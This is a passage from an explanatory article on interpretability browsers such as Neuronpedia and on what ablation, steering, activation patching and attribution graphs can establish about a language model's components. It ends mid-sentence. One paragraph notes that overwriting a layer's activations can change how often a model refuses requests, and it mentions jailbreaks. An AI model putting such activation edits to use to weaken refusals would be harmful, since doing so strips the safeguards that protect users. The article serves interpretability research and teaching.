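# Intervention Tools in Language Model Browsers: Ablation, Steering and Attribution Graphs as Tests of Interpretability Claims

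## What model-internals browsers show and what they let a user change

A model-internals browser is an interactive tool, usually a website, for inspecting the internal activity of a language model and often for changing it. A user types a sentence, sees which internal parts of the model become active, then switches one of those parts off or turns it up and compares the new output with the old. The tools come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers use them to support causal claims such as "this feature makes the model think of Texas". Much of what a browser displays is not evidence about causes, and how much evidence a user gains by changing a part depends on exactly what the change does to the model.

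### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, passes through the layers of the model, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ does this to the stream $x_l$ at one position:

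$$x_l' = x_l + \text{attention}(x_l,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l' + \text{MLP}(x_l')$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get the activations of several thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

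Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. This makes interventions easy to program. Software can subtract one component's contribution, or add a multiple of another vector, and then run the remaining layers as usual.

### Neurons, features and transcoders

Researchers first tried to read models neuron by neuron, with mixed results. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described it as the basic difficulty of neuron-level interpretation. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of many neurons. On that view,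 the right unit to study is the direction, not the single neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned parts, called features. In the basic design,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation $f_i(x)$ of feature $i$ is therefore zero unless $x$ points far enough along $w_i$, and when it is above zero the feature contributes that much of the direction $d_i$ to the sum. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of active features low. Each feature thus has a detecting half, $w_i$, and a writing half, $d_i$. The two need not match, and steering uses only the writing half. The dictionaries are large: Gemma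 Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, has one with about 131,000 features for a single layer of the model Gemma-2-27B. They are also imperfect, and the difference $x - \hat{x}$ is activity that no feature accounts for.

An SAE describes the model's state at one point. A transcoder has the same sparse form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons when someone traces a computation from layer to layer. A per-layer transcoder predicts only the MLP output of its own layer. A cross-layer transcoder, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* defines it, predicts the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

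The case against neurons as units of analysis is weaker than it once looked. A circuit of roughly a hundred MLP neurons is enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Browsers have since added neurons. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, the largest such site, used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce pages for 8.6 million of them.

### One feature page

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023. It is open source, and users can now search more than 50 million features and other vectors on it, each with its own page. For example, the page for feature 10 at layer 34 of Gemma-2-27B shows the label "testing" at the top, which another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, generated automatically. Further down, the page lists the tokens that the feature promotes, with a number for each, including " testing" (3.59), " Testing" (2.70)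 and " tests" (2.64). It also lists the tokens the feature suppresses, such as "Pinterest" (−0.71).

These numbers come from multiplying the feature's writing direction by the model's output matrix, not from measurements of the running model. They therefore show how the feature would change the logits if its contribution reached the end of the model unaltered. About ten layers follow layer 34, and any of them may respond to the feature in ways the list doesn't capture.

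Neuronpedia finds the top-activating texts by running the model. For this page it used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, and a feature page displays the passages on which the feature reached its highest values. Many pages also give the activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.041% for one feature, or about 1,300 tokens in a sample of this size. A reader sees perhaps the top few dozen of those, and weak activations can look quite different from strong ones.

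The last element is a test box. The user types any text, the site runs the model on it, and the page marks how active the feature is on each token. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the guide to these pages, recommends the box for checking theories about a feature. It is the only place on the page where a user can look for counterexamples, for instance by entering "exam" or "clinical trial" to see whether the "testing" feature also responds to them.

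The label deserves the least trust of these items, although it is the one people quote. The feature with a density of 0.041% is labelled "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the tokens it promotes are "typical", "example", "sample" and the Turkish word for "example". Labels also depend on what the labelling model is shown. According to Neuronpedia, one of the site's methods provides 24 tokens around each peak activation and the ten most promoted tokens. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), Lin describes a Gemma-2-2B feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". A newer method also uses the token right after each peak, which was always "8" for this feature, and labelled it "say 8". The older label describes what the feature responds to, while the newer one describes what it predicts. Lin concedes that the newer method may miss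 subtle patterns across longer texts, but attribution graphs show its labels by default for layers 16 to 25 of that model.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and a feature labeled "Texas" is active on the word "Dallas". At least two mechanisms could explain this. The model may identify the state first and then its capital, with the Texas feature carrying the intermediate result. Or it may go straight from Dallas to Austin, two cities that often appear together in text, while the Texas feature is active as a by-product that no later layer uses for this answer. The top-activating texts, the label and the test box would look the same either way, because they show only what accompanies the feature's activity. The list of promoted tokens adds only a calculation about the feature's direct path to the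 output, which the model may not rely on.

An intervention holds the prompt fixed and changes the feature. If the answer changes too, the user's edit must have caused the difference, which reading top-activating texts could not establish. It is harder to tell whether the result also shows that the feature means Texas, or that the model normally works this way.

Browsers offer three kinds of control. Ablation switches a component off by removing its contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Steering amplifies a component by adding its direction to the residual stream or scaling up its activation. The same slider usually accepts negative values, which push in the opposite direction. Tracing computes how much each active part contributes directly to each later part and to the output, and draws the result as an attribution graph. It changes nothing in the model. The graph is a hypothesis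 about the causes of one output, and testing it requires ablation and steering.

### What Neuronpedia offers

On Neuronpedia's steering page, the user picks a model and a feature, sets a strength and sends a message. The page shows replies from the default and steered models side by side. By default, the site adds strength × vector to the activations, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, and a negative strength "removes" the feature. However, subtracting a fixed amount cancels a feature exactly only when that amount equals the feature's activation. A second method comes closer to removing the feature. It splits the activations into a part along the vector and a remainder, then multiplies only the first part by the strength, so a strength of zero deletes that part. A third method caps how far the activations can go along the vector. Users can also upload their own vectors and set the temperature,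 which controls the randomness of the output. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so any difference between the two replies is due to the steering.

Circuit tracing became available in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library and an interface on Neuronpedia. A user types a prompt and in a few seconds gets an attribution graph, whose nodes link to the feature pages described above. Lin reported that after two weeks users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, all on Gemma-2-2B, the only model for which the site then made graphs on demand.

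At first, users could view a graph on the site but not test it there. In August 2025, as Lin described in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), they became able to group features into a supernode, such as "Texas", and steer it from the graph. On the Dallas prompt, steering the Texas group down made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and steering the "capital" group down made it answer "Texas". Adding a California feature that was not in the graph produced "Sacramento". Lin called the first two results "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed chain of steps, but noted that they do not prove it. They do count against a simple association between Dallas and Austin, because a model with no separate step for the state would have no obvious reason to answer with another state's capital.

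Later additions covered more models and more of their components. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, from November 2025 users could also steer from graphs on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For Gemma-2-2B, they could rebuild a graph with a different set of transcoders and compare the two. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) introduced tracing for Google's Gemma 3 models. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that include attention as well as MLPs, for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The Jacobian lens, added in July 2026, lists the concepts a model represents at each token and lets the user swap one for another.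 Neuronpedia warned that it is easy to overdo the swap in small models.

All of this was still running in late November 2026. Neuronpedia then listed models ranging from Pythia-70M, with about 70 million parameters, to far larger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not every function works on every model. Steering needs a model that the site runs live, and Neuronpedia caps it at 240 requests an hour. In August 2025, a graph on Qwen3-4B could take at most 64 tokens, about three sentences. A year later Neuronpedia moved to its own software, and Lin (2026) wrote in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the extra speed allows higher request limits, larger models and more tokens in each application, so the 64-token limit is probably out of date.

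### Other tools

Users who need more than the website offers can run the tracing library themselves. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Users can set a feature to any value, including zero, so the library covers all three kinds of control. NNsight, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research project that gives academics access to large models, replaces the menu of buttons with code. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that the user writes ordinary Python inside a block that marks one run of the model, and the software collects the requested changes and carries them out when the block ends. The user can read or overwrite any activation, even if no one has trained an SAE for it. However, users must know which activation to change and what to compare it with, choices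 that a website makes for them.

Two earlier browsers let users intervene on other units. OpenAI released the code for Transformer Debugger in March 2024 to help users investigate why a model chose one token over another. Users can switch off neurons, attention heads or SAE features in GPT-2 Small and follow the connections between them. Monitor, which the nonprofit lab Transluce released in October 2024, shows machine-written descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and lets users strengthen or suppress groups of these neurons.

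Anthropic's HeadVis (May 2026) is mainly a tool for inspecting attention heads. It shows which tokens a head attends to across a large body of text, and it can break an attention score down into pairs of features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has two online demonstrations, one with some of the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B. The open-source release doesn't let users type in a new sentence or rank all heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens, although the paper's case studies used both functions. Neuronpedia has hosted a version since June, and its *Introduction* reports more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

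Hosted tools can also disappear, which makes experiments run on them harder to repeat. The company Goodfire once offered a desktop interface for inspecting and steering Llama-3-8B, which it presented in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its posts saying that it had deprecated both the interface and the API behind it. Its SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B is still available on Neuronpedia, where users have been able to steer with it since November 2025.

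## What a changed output proves about a component

When a user turns down the "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt and the model stops answering "Austin", the edit caused the difference. People usually report something stronger, such as "the model thinks of Texas here". That statement combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Six claims about one feature

| Claim about the "Texas" feature | Evidence that would support it |
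|---|---|
| It carries information about Texas | Its activation predicts whether a text concerns Texas |
| It affects the output | Changing it changes the answer |
| It is necessary for "Austin" | Without it, the model no longer answers "Austin" |
| It is sufficient for "Austin" | Copying its activation into a run on another state's prompt produces "Austin" |
| It mediates between "Dallas" and "Austin" | Replacing "Dallas" changes the feature, and that change in the feature changes the answer |
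| It represents Texas in general | The same results hold on many prompts, including ones unlike the first |

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal to separate carrying information from affecting the output. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that layer carries information about refusal. It may not compute refusal, because its activity could be a by-product, like that of a Texas feature that no later layer uses. If researchers overwrite the activations and the model refuses more or less often, they have shown that editing the layer affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

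Activation patching can test whether a component's activation is necessary or sufficient for an output. A researcher saves the activation from a run on one prompt and writes it into a run on another. To test necessity, the researcher writes activations from a changed prompt, say one about Oakland, into the Dallas run. If "Austin" disappears, the original activations were necessary. To test sufficiency, the researcher writes the Dallas activations into the Oakland run. If "Austin" appears, those activations were sufficient to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first test noising and the second denoising.

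Noising a component can break the answer even if denoising it doesn't restore the answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B are both right (an AND). Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If C needs only one of the two (an OR), denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect. A user who only switches features off, one at a time, will therefore find A and B in the first case but miss them in the second.

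Whether a component is sufficient also depends on the rest of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. But it recommends testing this by denoising, which leaves every other component running on the second prompt. A "Texas" feature may produce "Austin" in the Oakland run only because that prompt also asks for a capital.

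### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation is easiest to see with numbers. Let $A$ be the activation of a "Dallas" feature, $B$ the activation of a later "Texas" feature, and $Y$ the margin of the answer, meaning the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of a rival. Suppose that

$$B = A, \qquad Y = 2A + 3B$$

so that Dallas promotes Austin both by itself and by way of Texas. On the original prompt $A = 1$, which gives $B = 1$ and $Y = 5$. Three edits are possible:

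- Set $A$ to 0 and let the model recompute $B$. Both are now 0 and $Y$ falls to 0, so the total effect of $A$ is 5.
- Set $A$ to 0 but hold $B$ at 1. $Y$ falls to 3, so the direct effect is 2.
- Leave $A$ at 1 and set $B$ to 0, the value it would have had without Dallas. $Y$ falls to 2, so the indirect effect through Texas is 3.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In practice, researchers usually change the prompt instead of a feature and patch one component at a time. They then measure the indirect effect of the new prompt through that component, as Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

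It is tempting to get the direct effect by subtraction, but this fails when the two features interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why. In the example, add a term to the rule for the margin:

$$Y = 2A + 3B + \lambda\,(A-1)(B-A)$$

The new term is zero whenever $A$ keeps its original value of 1, and also whenever $B$ takes the value that $A$ normally gives it. Every edit to a single feature meets one of these conditions, so the total effect stays at 5 and the indirect effect at 3 whatever $\lambda$ is. But the direct effect is $2 + \lambda$. If $\lambda = -2$, Dallas has no direct effect, and a user can detect this only by changing $A$ while holding $B$ fixed.

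Such interactions may be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues tested one using indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its criteria in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

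Testing each link in a causal chain separately also doesn't show that the first step causes the last. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling downhill and ducks. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Likewise, "Dallas" may activate the Texas feature, and that feature may promote "Austin", but "Dallas" may not promote "Austin" overall if "Dallas" also triggers something that cancels the effect.

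### The usual argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference that users draw from a click looks like this:

1. I changed component C.
2. The output changed as I would expect from C's label.
3. A change of this kind would be unlikely if the label were wrong.
4. So the label is right.

Even with true premises, the conclusion is only probable. How probable depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{change})} = \frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{change} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

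Suppose that ablating a feature correctly labeled "Texas" removes the output "Austin" 90% of the time, and that ablating an important but mislabeled feature removes it 60% of the time. Seeing "Austin" disappear then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by only 1.5. If the user instead swaps in a California feature, the output might become "Sacramento" 90% of the time when the labels are correct and 3% of the time otherwise. Seeing "Sacramento" would then multiply the odds by 30. These percentages are invented, but a successful prediction is stronger evidence for a label when it is specific.

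A component's activation usually reflects more than its label describes, so changing the component can alter more than the user intended. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing some of them can hurt the answer by removing any of this information. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so the user knows much better what the edit removed.

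Whether the output changed "as expected" depends on what the user measures. Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons left it at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for the same kind of effect in three smaller models, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

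Patching raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Yavuz also patched the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, and this alone removed most of the correct answer's lead. So the output switched to "Simba" partly because disrupting these neurons weakened "Scar", and a user who sees only the final word cannot tell how much this contributed.

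### Three cases where the argument fails

The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that the change would be unlikely if the label were wrong. This premise can fail because intervening on a mislabeled component can also change the output. Conversely, the output may not change even when the label is correct.

Ablating a feature can leave the output unchanged even if the feature helped produce it. Mueller illustrates this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one makes no difference, yet it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Similarly, if two features are each enough to produce "Austin", ablating either one leaves the answer intact, and the user wrongly dismisses both. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed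 one, can hide a feature's role in a similar way.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes three connections in GPT-2 that form a single chain from the input to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy on the John-and-Mary task at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is odd, because one would expect cutting one link in a chain to do as much harm as cutting two. Someone testing the connections one at a time would have concluded that all three were dispensable.

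Some components matter to almost any output. If removing a feature makes a model produce nonsense on every prompt, it will also stop the model from answering "Austin". That change fits every possible label for the feature equally well, so the ratio above is 1.

Milder versions are harder to spot. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons. Zeroing them cut the margin of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin barely moved. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on. There was no sign that they carried anything about a particular capital,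 such as Paris, although the zeroing results alone would have looked like good evidence for "capital neurons".

**A direction that forces a word.** The logit of "Austin" is, apart from some rescaling, the product $u \cdot x$ of the token's output vector $u$ and the final residual stream $x$. Adding $\alpha u$ to the stream gives

$$u \cdot (x + \alpha u) = u \cdot x + \alpha \lVert u \rVert^2$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model will say "Austin" after a pancake recipe. This shows that adding the direction is sufficient to produce the word, but the edit would work equally well if the model never produced the direction by itself. An edit in an earlier layer can similarly activate a route that is normally dormant. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses this example to distinguish successful edits from natural mechanisms. Steering experiments are especially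 prone to this problem.

### Controls

The most common control is to edit random features. The random features should match the chosen ones in number and layer, and the edits should be the same size, since any large disturbance may change an answer. One random draw is not enough. Even with 19, a chosen feature that was no different from the random ones would have the largest effect one time in 20.

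Comparison with random features is also a weak test. Yavuz picked neurons because they had large effects, so random ones were unlikely to do as well. The capital neurons passed this control but failed a more informative one, which replaces a feature's activation with its value on a similar prompt with different content. For the Texas feature, that would be its value on the Oakland prompt.

Tests on unrelated prompts help identify components that matter to everything. If ablating the Texas feature also ruins the answer to a question about photosynthesis, the feature's label is doubtful. Yavuz's neurons for the two-step questions were fairly specific. Patching them on their own question removed 1.5 to 1.9 times the original margin, enough to reverse the preference, but patching them on other two-step questions removed only 0.09 to 0.18 times the margin.

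Users should also write down their predictions before they move the slider, because a browser makes it easy to try other strengths, features or wordings until a result seems to support the claim. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a convincing result by accident, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Yavuz fixed the definitions and decision rules before each step and listed every later change in an appendix. A browser user can do the same in a minute by writing, for example, "With the Texas feature at zero, I expect another state's capital, and I expect no change on these five other prompts."

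### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

All these controls test one component at a time. Two methods instead test claims about a whole computation, such as "the model finds the state and then its capital."

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) builds on the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations can be swapped without hurting performance. Suppose the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and a later component D checks whether either condition holds. A should get the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so its activation on one can replace its activation on the other. The third number should not matter. The algorithm works backward from the output and makes all such replacements together. It draws each activation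 at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and it replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood applied this to induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In a small model with two attention layers, the simple account of how these heads work recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, in which the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information travels along additional paths, recovered 86%. In a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, Redwood's hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88%. The most detailed hypothesis recovered the least; more detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

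A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If every Texas prompt in the data also mentions Dallas, the test cannot distinguish a Texas detector from a Dallas detector. A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves out a component that works against the behavior. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, and that these helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size.

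Causal abstraction compares the network with an explicit algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher first assigns a group of neurons to each intermediate result. Take the input (pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square), for which the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. Then copy the first group's activations from a run on (square, pentagon; triangle, triangle), where the first pair doesn't match. The algorithm now has two mismatches and returns "true", so the network should switch to "true" as well. The share of such swaps after which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

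$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the same output in network and algorithm}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

This test is much stricter than checking whether an answer disappears, because each swap has one correct result, which often differs from the original answer. The Dallas experiment that produced "Sacramento" was an informal version of this test with a single swap.

### When several explanations pass

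Even perfect scores may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 distinct matches with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

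As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is partly responsible for the multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

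Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might vanish in models larger than these toy ones, though they think someone would have to show that it does. Chen and colleagues found that it persists in GPT-2. They searched for subnetworks that could do the John-and-Mary task alone, penalizing the reuse of connections from subnetworks they had already found. Two of the subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task are active in parallel. That goes a little too far, because a subnetwork that works in isolation may not be one that the intact model relies on.

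Part of the variety also comes from using too loose a criterion for success. Chen and colleagues count a subnetwork as successful if it scores the right name above the wrong one. With another search method, they also tried requiring subnetworks to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair then shared 34% of their combined connections, compared with 6.4% under a looser criterion. A browser user who checks only the top answer is also using a looser criterion.

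*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its different-looking circuits were the same computation in different places, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a chatbot, but it doesn't support the claim that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas, because a rival explanation with equal scores may not include that step.

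### Is necessity too much to ask?

If several components can each produce a behavior on their own, none of them is necessary, so a user who counts only necessary components as causes will reject them all. Mueller argues that researchers should accept a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behavior *or* if injecting it where it is normally inactive produces the behavior. The second condition needs care because a direction that merely forces the model to output a word would also meet it. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. Usually the contributions add up, so removing one still lowers the logit a little.

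Yavuz's measurements fit that description. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that turned "Scar" into "Simba" had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. On 17 of the 28 questions where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller margin takes a smaller change to reverse.

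Whether a feature counts as necessary therefore depends partly on how close the model was to another answer. When mechanisms work in parallel, measuring how much each one contributes is more useful. On the Dallas prompt, a user would record how far the margin for "Austin" falls without the Texas feature, even if the answer stays the same, and repeat the ablation with the other likely routes switched off.

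## Ablation: removing a component and measuring the loss

A user who "removes" the Texas feature is replacing its activation with another number, because later layers always read some vector from the residual stream. The choice of number can change the size of the measured effect severalfold and sometimes reverse its sign.

### What takes the component's place

Let $A(x)$ be a component's value on the prompt $x$. Li and Janson (2024) compare the common replacements for $A(x)$ in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and propose another, optimal ablation.

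| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What changes if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$, the average over a set of prompts | What changes if the component stays at its usual level? |
| Resample | $A(X')$, where $X'$ is a random other prompt | What changes if the component carries information about the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $A(x')$, where $x'$ differs from $x$ in one chosen respect | How much does that one difference matter by way of this component? |
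| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_a(X), M(X))]$ | How well can the model do with no information from the component? |

In the last row, $M_a(X)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, $M(X)$ is its normal output, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. Counterfactual ablation is the noising test from activation patching.

Suppose the Texas feature has an activation of 8 on the Dallas prompt and an average of 2 over a set of questions about American cities, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Austin". Replacing the activation with $v$ changes the logit by

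$$\Delta = 0.5\,(v - 8)$$

Zero ablation lowers the logit by 4 and mean ablation lowers it by 3. Swapping in a value of 10 from another prompt raises it by 1, and a user who tried only that prompt might conclude that the feature suppresses "Austin". The average change over many random prompts is again −3, but only because this toy logit is linear in the activation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially among them. If $L$ is the squared error in the logit, the optimal constant in the example is also 2. In a real model the later layers respond nonlinearly, so Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent.

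*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head or a neuron, because nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Most SAE features, however, are at zero on nearly every token. A feature that is active on 0.041% of tokens, with an activation of 8 each time, averages about 0.003 over all text. Mean and zero ablation are practically the same for such a feature, unless the user takes the average over prompts that often activate it, as in the example.

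Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Replacing an activation that encodes "Texas" with one from a prompt about Ohio removes "Texas" but also passes "Ohio" to later layers, where it may conflict with the rest of their input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. For the median attention head or MLP on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the harm from a typical zero ablation comes from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation came much closer to optimal ablation, but it needs a well-matched second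 prompt and leaves in place whatever the two prompts share.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its matched partner, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces its activation with the value from the partner prompt. If the Texas feature's activation is 8 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt, zero ablation on the Dallas prompt is the same as the swap. If its activation on the Oakland prompt is 4 instead, zero ablation is a dose of −3 and changes the activation by twice as much as the swap would. The dose from zero ablation therefore depends on the pair of prompts, and the user does not choose it.

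### Logits, probabilities and KL divergence

The drop of 4 in the example is a change in a single logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so researchers usually track the difference between two logits. For the prompt "Tirana, the capital of", *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) takes the logit of Albania and subtracts the logit of the country that fits a paired prompt, such as Brazil. When many answers are right, the paper uses probabilities instead. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", it adds up the probabilities of 42 to 99 and subtracts those of 00 to 41.

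A large change in a logit can produce only a small change in probability. Suppose "Austin" has one serious rival, whose logit stays the same, and ablating the feature lowers the logit of "Austin" by 4. If "Austin" led by 6 before, its probability falls from 0.998 to 0.881. If it led by 2, its probability falls from 0.881 to 0.119. The feature has the same effect on the logit in both cases, but a user who watches the probability bars would call it minor in the first and decisive in the second.

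The third common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution over next tokens before ablation, $p$, with the distribution after it, $q$:

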